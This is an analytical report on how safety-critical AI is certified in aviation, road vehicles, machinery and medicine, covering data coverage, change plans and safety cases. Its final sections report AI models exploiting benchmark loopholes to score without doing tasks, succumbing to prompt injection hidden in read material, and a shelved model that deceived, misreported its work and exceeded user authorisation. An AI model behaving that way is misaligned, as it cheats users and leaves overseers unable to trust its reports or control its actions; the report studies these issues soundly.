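Objective DM-08 in Issue 2 requires the test data to cover the whole operational design domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA does not say what level is necessary. In an earlier case study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, people judged the spread of the data by looking at a plot.

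Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a number instead. They work at DLR, the German aerospace centre, and their example is VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by changing their vertical speed. The calculation goes as follows:

1. They divide each input into bins. Relative altitude has 100 bins of 30 feet, the vertical speed of each aircraft has 32, the time until the aircraft are closest has 60 of one second each, and the previous advice has nine values. This gives 55,296,000 combinations.
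2. They ignore the previous advice and consider only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, which leaves 192,000.
3. They remove encounters that cannot become a conflict, meaning a vertical gap under 100 feet. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at most 53 feet a second. With ten seconds left, only gaps of up to about 100 + 10 × 53 = 630 feet matter. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. That leaves 76,416.
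4. A combination counts as covered if the data include at least one point in it, and all of them must be covered.

The existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had collected the data with coverage in mind, but it shows that even a large dataset can miss most combinations. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

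The percentage is measurable, but it depends on the choices in the first three steps. Halving the width of the bins for the three remaining inputs would multiply the number of combinations by eight. Stefani and colleagues write that their reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but this can hold only for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also doubtful, because mistaken advice to reverse course could turn one into a conflict.

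Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that one data point for a combination does not show the model behaves correctly there. To claim an error rate of at most 1% in every combination, a tester would need 299 error-free encounters in each, or about 23 million in total. A simulator could run that many, but for a camera, engineers could not even list the combinations, because no short set of variables describes a street.

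In another objective, LM-16, EASA asks the applicant to evaluate the model's performance on tests that cover every pair of domain parameters. This is easier to check but much weaker. In the version of VerticalCAS with 192,000 combinations, 6,000 well-chosen tests would cover every pair and leave 97% of the combinations untried. The tests could include a small gap with little time left, and a small gap with a fast climb, without combining all three. EASA does ask for coverage of the whole domain when the applicant checks that the trained model remains stable under small disturbances.

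### What EASA's own research found

EASA commissioned a two-year project to find practical ways of meeting such objectives. *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, May 2024) reports the results. The project partners, Airbus Protect, the French laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, tried methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding mid-air collisions (the ACAS Xu system).

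One of the project's three tasks concerned generalisation, meaning how well a model maintains its performance on new data. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse the model can perform on that data. The bounds were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones. A typical bound loosens as the network becomes more complex, until it allows an error rate of 100% and so rules nothing out. Some measures used to predict generalisation even gave better scores to models that generalised worse.

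Assessing the completeness and representativeness of data, another of the tasks, was no easier. The project identified more than fifteen factors that influence them, and no tool it tested could isolate even some of these factors. An expert had to interpret every result. The methods could prove mostly local robustness, as with the verifiers described earlier, except for some models with few inputs. Belkacem and colleagues recommend combining proofs, statistical tests and trials in realistic conditions.

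They also ask what a target such as 95% accuracy means when nobody has said how the 5% of errors are distributed. A damage detector that misses one small dent in 20 is very different from one that finds every dent but misses lightning strikes.

EASA asks for some evidence that its own research project could not produce for deep networks, and it concedes in Issue 2 that current technology may fall short of some objectives. An applicant with a deep network will therefore have to rely more on test results, a narrow domain and protection elsewhere in the system, which is a good reason to keep such networks out of the most critical functions.

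### Where the rules stand

The concept papers are guidance. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will then adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 applications, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, to Issue 2.

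In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposed rules will require organisations to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them, so the organisation applying for approval would choose the indicators. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says AI should meet the same standards as any other system, which is reasonable. It also objects to any "black box" whose decision-making people cannot understand or track. Taken strictly, that objection would exclude most deep networks, including one that might spot a glider the pilot has overlooked.

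Industry bodies are writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to go with the rules. It sets out a development process for machine-learning components and was still a draft in October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026). Engineers can follow a draft, as the makers of the helicopter weight estimator did, but they may have to redo work if the final text differs.

### The first approvals

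Daedalean's traffic detector has been the leading candidate for a first approval. It uses cameras to look for things such as gliders, birds and parachutes, and alerts the pilot. It supplements existing traffic-avoidance equipment, and the pilot still decides what to do, so it fits Level 1. AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean was seeking approval for aeroplane and helicopter versions from both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration at assurance level C.

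In October 2025 AOPA, an American pilots' association, wrote that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, an EASA manager, had said a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. It does not name the product, but Daedalean's seems likely. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected runway-overrun warning systems to be certified first.

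No approval seems to have been announced since. EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance, research and proposed rules among its recent work, but no approved product. The detector may still be under review, or it may have been approved with little notice. Either way, outsiders cannot yet see what EASA accepts as "necessary" completeness for a camera. The first approval will matter mostly because it could show this, and it will be far more useful to other applicants if EASA or the company publishes the detector's miss rate, the distances at which it was measured and how the test flights were chosen.

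### How the road standards divide the work

Three standards cover different reasons why the braking car might fail to stop for someone:

| Cause | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A memory fault changes the network's weights. | ISO 26262, on malfunctions |
| Low sun blinds a camera that is working as designed. | ISO 21448, on insufficient performance without a fault |
| The training images include hardly any wheelchair users. | ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles |

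The last two overlap, since a detector trained on poor data also performs insufficiently without having a fault. ISO/PAS 8800 adds detail about the AI itself. According to *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025), it describes safety-related properties of AI systems, which the manufacturer uses to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. The central product of ISO/PAS 8800 is the safety case. Another standard, UL 4600, helps an assessor check whether the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle is reasonably complete and well formed.

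None of these standards limits how many pedestrians a detector may miss. ISO 26262 sets target rates for random hardware failures, and its strictest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. However, those targets don't cover mistakes a neural network makes when the hardware is working correctly.

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. The first binding UN rules on automated driving, Regulation No. 157 of 2020, apply to cars that keep their lane without the driver's constant attention, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The manufacturer must show an approval authority that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Assessors audit the manufacturer's safety management and hazard analysis, then test the car on a track and on public roads. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation, under which a manufacturer submits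 a safety case for the entire automated driving system.

Regulation No. 157 also sets some firm limits. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. An assessor can check this with a dummy on a track. A car that hits the dummy has failed, but a pass is much less informative. By the zero-failure formula, one clean run supports only the claim that the car would hit at most 95% of such pedestrians. Track tests can expose a car that lacks a basic ability, but evidence about rare failures has to come from the manufacturer's safety case.

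### Machinery without settled criteria

An AI system with a camera above a circular saw could stop the blade when a hand comes too close. Manufacturers already sell some systems like this as assistance functions, so another safeguard still has to protect the worker. If the AI system became the safeguard, the saw could have fewer fixed guards and be used more flexibly.

Engineers have a formula for how far from a blade to place a light curtain, an older safeguard. Machinery standards assume that a hand moves at up to two metres a second. If the blade takes a tenth of a second to stop, the curtain must be at least 20 centimetres away, plus an allowance for how far a finger can get through before the curtain reacts. The same formula works for a camera only if the network detects the hand, and engineers have no comparable rule for how often the network may fail to detect a hand in a dusty glove.

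Wolny and colleagues, from two German federal agencies and the research institute Fraunhofer IESE, examined how the EU's new Machinery Regulation treats machine-learning systems. The regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a notified body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning those that keep learning in use. This does not include a network that stops learning before sale. A device that detects people may still need a notified body, but only if no harmonised standard covers it.

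That condition mattered under the AI Act, which Wolny and colleagues read in 2025 as treating a safety component as high-risk only if it needed a third-party assessment. The same camera could therefore be high-risk while a harmonised standard was missing and be exempt from the high-risk duties once one appeared, even though the danger of injury was the same. The duties may have changed since then, because an amendment reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu allows limits on them where product law already protects people equally well.

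A notified body that receives the saw has few criteria for assessing it. Wolny and colleagues find no argument in either law for why meeting its requirements would make a machine safe, and no statement of how detailed the supporting standards must be. Safety cases could fill this gap, but they are rare in machinery, and the sector's main safety standards do not require them. Wolny and colleagues knew of no detailed published safety case for AI in a machine, and they warn that following the existing guidance hardly guarantees that a notified body will accept the result.

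### Who sets the threshold and who checks it

| | Aviation | Road vehicles under UN rules | Machinery in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The authority limits how often the function may fail. The applicant derives figures for the model. | The rules fix some test scenarios. The manufacturer argues that the remaining risk is reasonable. | The manufacturer, where no harmonised standard exists |
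| Who checks it | The aviation authority | An approval authority or a technical service working for it | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the product |
| What the evidence concerns | The development process and the learned component, then the system containing it | The manufacturer's safety management and the whole vehicle | The machine or safety component, with no agreed form of evidence for the learned part |

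In all three sectors, the company seeking approval proposes the figures for its own learned component. Aviation has the best safeguard against convenient figures, because applicants must show that theirs fit a failure limit the authority sets for everyone. Carmakers have more freedom because there is no agreed number for "unreasonable" risk, although the fixed scenarios set a minimum level of performance. In the United States, carmakers also certify their own cars against federal standards and need no approval before sale.

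Evidence about the whole vehicle covers the brakes, the radar and the way their errors combine, which evidence about the component leaves out. But it makes rare failures of the network harder to find, since a track test covers only a few scenes. Aviation's approach examines the network in more detail but takes longer, and EASA has so far limited it to functions whose failure would not be catastrophic.

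The gap in machinery is the most urgent to close. A saw can injure someone as badly as a car can, and a manufacturer may choose which notified body to approach. Without a shared limit on how often a camera may fail to detect a hand, two bodies could reach opposite decisions about the same camera, and the manufacturer would have an incentive to choose the more lenient one.

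## Does a certificate hold when the model is updated or serves many purposes?

A certificate covers one version of a system in one setting, and both can change. Suppose a notified body approves a camera that stops a saw when a hand comes too close. A year later, the manufacturer retrains the camera's neural network to reduce false alarms, and the factory buys darker gloves. The notified body has tested neither change, so its certificate gives little reason to believe that the saw is still safe.

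### What changes after certification

A manufacturer knows when it retrains its own network, but many companies build products on a supplier's language model, which the supplier can update without telling them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification. A company that cannot freeze the model cannot promise that customers are using the version an assessor tested. It could look for a supplier who keeps fixed versions available and announces changes.

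Freezing the model doesn't prevent distribution shift. If a city legalises electric scooters after the braking car is approved, the car will encounter riders who stand upright and move at 20 km/h, and the test images may have included hardly any of them.

Medicine has the same problem. According to *AEGIS*, manufacturers generally lock the model in a machine-learning medical device before selling it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised over 1,500 such devices by June 2026. Their accuracy can still decline as patients and equipment change. The FDA's adverse event database doesn't capture a gradual decline, because manufacturers don't have to report one. If a scanner used to find 95% of tumours and now finds 90%, each extra miss looks like the misses that doctors already expect.

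### Monitoring and reassessment

To catch such a decline, a manufacturer needs an indicator, a limit and a planned response. Suppose the braking car was certified on the assumption that it misses one person in 10,000. The manufacturer would then expect ten misses in 100,000 encounters, and could count misses in service and order a reassessment if there are 16 or more. This rule would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time if the miss rate had not changed, and would detect a doubled rate about 84% of the time.

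At 1,000 encounters per million kilometres, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a year would need a year to collect this evidence. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the people the cars meet, collecting enough evidence to apply the same rule to them alone would take a century. The manufacturer also has to learn of every miss, but a car that fails to detect someone may record nothing unusual unless the driver brakes or the radar gives a conflicting reading.

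Reassessment should therefore depend on more than error counts. A new model version, a different camera or a launch in another country can trigger it immediately. Nirujan and colleagues describe software that enforces such rules automatically by blocking an update if it misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origin. They found many designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic use. Research on safety cases has a similar gap. Of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, at most a tenth connected safety claims to monitoring in service and to decisions based on that monitoring.

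### Approving changes in advance

A full reassessment of every update would be slow and could discourage manufacturers from correcting known faults. The FDA therefore allows them to seek approval for future changes when they first apply to sell a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a plan with three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
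- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their effects, including benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another application. These may include updates that the software makes automatically. Changes outside the plan still need a new application if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

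Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has already been updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original limits for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the system identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. Before releasing the update, the developers also had to compare its performance in subgroups of patients with that of the previous version.

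The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this definition must be. A plan to "retrain on new data to improve accuracy" would permit almost any change. A plan worth approving has to name the data, the tests and the results that would stop the update.

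### An update that helps most people and harms some

Suppose the maker of the braking car tests an old and a new detector on the same images of 10,000 people, 100 of them in wheelchairs.

| | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users (100) | 2 | 6 |
| Everyone else (9,900) | 98 | 54 |
| Total (10,000) | 100 | 60 |

The overall miss rate falls from 1% to 0.6%, but the rate for wheelchair users rises from 2% to 6%. The update would pass under a change plan based only on the overall rate.

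Checking each group separately may not be enough either. For updates, Lee and colleagues suggest showing that there is no statistically significant decline from the previous version. Suppose the six wheelchair users missed by the new version include the two missed by the old one. The update has made the result worse for four people and better for none. If the versions were equally good for this group, four changes would all be for the worse one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time. That is above the usual 5% limit, so the decline is not statistically significant and the update passes.

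A non-inferiority test, like the one for Fibresolve's subgroups, puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer sets a margin in advance, such as one percentage point, and has to show with 95% confidence that the new version is worse than the old one by no more than that margin. Four new misses among 100 people are compatible with a true rate of new misses of about 9%, so this update fails. Even an update that caused no new misses would need about 300 wheelchair users in the test to pass, so the smallest group can determine how large the whole test has to be.

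Rejecting the update also has a drawback, because the new version misses 40 fewer people in total. The developers might avoid the choice by adding images of wheelchair users and retraining. If that doesn't work, someone has to decide how much worse the car may become for one group when it improves overall. It is better to decide this in the change plan, before anyone knows which group will be worse off.

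The developers should also compare each update with the version that the assessor originally approved. If each update is allowed to miss one percentage point more than the one before, the tenth could be ten points worse than the certified version. Fibresolve's fixed limits prevent this decline in its overall results.

### Models without a single purpose

People use the same general-purpose language model to summarise contracts, write programs and ask about their symptoms. The model has no single intended use, so testers have no bounded domain from which to draw a random sample. They could mix programming questions with medical ones, but the average score would depend on the proportions and might not reflect how well the model performs for either group of users.

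One way around this is to certify each application. A chatbot that answers questions about train tickets has a domain that testers can sample by drawing on passengers' real questions. BSI's language-model service likewise tests the finished application. Certifying each application gives buyers the most useful information but takes a lot of work, and one update to the underlying model could affect thousands of certified applications.

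An assessor could instead examine the developer's processes, such as how it tests models and who can stop a release. One assessment could then cover every model the company makes, but a company with good procedures can still release a bad model. The assessor should also check whether outsiders have enough time and access to find problems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers get days instead of weeks to test a new model. They often share one interface that limits how many requests they can send, which rules out large tests.

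Developers can also write a safety case about particular harms, for example arguing that the model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Such a claim applies whatever people use the model for, so testing it requires a search for ways to make the model cause the harm, not a sample of ordinary use. Finding one way refutes the claim, but finding none is evidence only about the methods the testers tried.

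### A reusable template

Lee and colleagues, mostly at the Australian research agency CSIRO, offer a template for writing such safety cases that matches types of claim with suitable arguments and evidence. A claim can be absolute ("the system is acceptably safe for summarising documents"), comparative ("it is at least as safe as the previous version") or limited to stated conditions, such as text-only use by authorised staff. It can also rest on something the system cannot do.

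Some of these inabilities come from outside controls that an assessor can inspect, such as a blocked internet connection. Others come from training, which can make a model tend to refuse dangerous requests. An assessor has to test refusals by trying to overcome them, so the evidence for them is usually weaker.

The template includes four patterns for common problems:

| Problem | Main claim | What an assessor should question |
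|---|---|---|
| Testing keeps revealing new abilities and risks. | The system is safe for stated tasks under stated controls. | How thorough was the search? |
| Nobody knows the correct answers. | The system is at least as safe as an accepted alternative. | Is the alternative safe enough? |
| The system keeps changing. | It remains acceptably safe after this update. | Could the test have detected a decline? |
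| Several numerical limits apply. | The system meets them in a stated setting. | Who chose the limits, and why? |

Lee and colleagues try the second pattern on a system for evaluating bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid, and the system replaces one of them with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. No score is definitively correct, so they claim in the safety case that a person working with the AI is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it. The limit was 5%, and they conclude that the system can be safely adopted.

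The evidence seems too weak for that conclusion. If inconsistency means the share of bids on which the reviewers disagreed, the difference between 2.8% and 3.0% is less than half a bid. Even the claim that inconsistency is under 5% is borderline, because a process with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce five or fewer disagreements in 200 bids about 6% of the time. Agreement also does not show that the scores are right or fair, since a person and an AI may share a prejudice against small suppliers. The template makes these gaps easier to find because it requires an explicit comparison and limit. The result would also need rechecking whenever the AI's supplier changed the model.

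Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that general-purpose AI has too many rare defects to fix one by one, and no template removes that concern. Suppose a model has 10,000 defects, each affecting one prompt in a million, and no two affect the same prompt. Together they cause errors in 1% of answers. A test with 10,000 prompts would reveal about 100 errors, nearly all from different defects, and repairing all of those defects would lower the error rate only to about 0.99%.

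The test would still measure the 1% fairly well if the prompts resembled real use. Such a measurement may be enough for a limited application where an occasional error does little harm. Where one error could be disastrous, Bloomfield and Rushby's argument supports guards and limits on what the model can do.

### What cheating rates show

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 to compare models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios.

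A gap this large is very unlikely to be luck. A company that wants a model to work unsupervised has good reason to avoid one that cheats in most runs. But the rates do not estimate how often a model would cheat in that company's own work, because the scenarios are not a random sample of that work. A model that cheats in one out of five runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 also averages 0.8%. For a company whose tasks resemble that one scenario, the relevant rate is 20%.

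Other tests give different figures. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. A model's cheating rate also depends on its instructions. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that results in four scenarios were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

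A low cheating rate is also weak evidence about other hazards. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* notes that performance can vary greatly with the type of test. When attackers hid malicious instructions in the material a model was reading, they succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed about 79% of the time. Real attacks resemble one another, so the true figure could be much lower, but a certificate would still have to state how many attempts it covers.

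Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models the tracker covers. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* also advertises its work for leading AI companies, and its co-founder Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. The results don't obviously favour its partners, since Nvidia's open models were among the worst. Still, a formal third-party certifier would need a clearer separation from the companies whose products it assesses.

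### Which configuration did the testers assess?

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, so the average would be a poor estimate for any of these three.

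Anthropic replied that some of Claude's main safeguards may have been off, because part of the test used an interface for software developers instead of the website. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers from both and found similar results. Anthropic's objection is valid in principle, but the comparison is evidence that the interface does not explain Claude's high error rate. Publishing both sets of results would let outsiders judge how similar they are.

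Meta had made a related objection in 2024, after researchers found that its Llama 2 model wrongly said Californians could vote by text message. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers, and that its consumer product, Meta AI, mostly referred people to election authorities when given the same questions. Both results could be accurate, since one applies to companies building chatbots on Llama 2 and the other to people using Meta AI.

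A certificate for a chatbot therefore has to identify the model version, instructions, filters, web search access and interface. It also needs a date. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's election answers, so October's figure may no longer apply. Even a chatbot that hasn't been modified can start giving wrong answers when a state changes its voter registration deadline.

### When a developer applies its own criteria

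Developers also decide for themselves whether a new version is safe enough to release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work.

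Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new version had improved in other ways. It was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its limits while letting it work through obstacles. As with the detector and the wheelchair users, averaging all the results could have hidden the decline. OpenAI evidently treated staying within scope as a requirement, and better performance elsewhere could not make up for failing to meet it.

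The decision meant giving up a planned launch, which is good evidence that OpenAI's criteria constrained it in this case. OpenAI could also examine the model for longer than many outside testers can, and stop it before the public used it. But OpenAI set the criteria, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so this was a first-party assessment. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the original news report did not name them. Without knowing the tests and the limits for passing them, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or how narrowly other models passed.

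OpenAI could also change its criteria before the next release. To get a certificate, the company would have to commit to its criteria in advance and let an independent assessor repeat the tests on the version and configuration that customers will use. If the assessor published the results, buyers could see how the model's behaviour had changed since the previous release.
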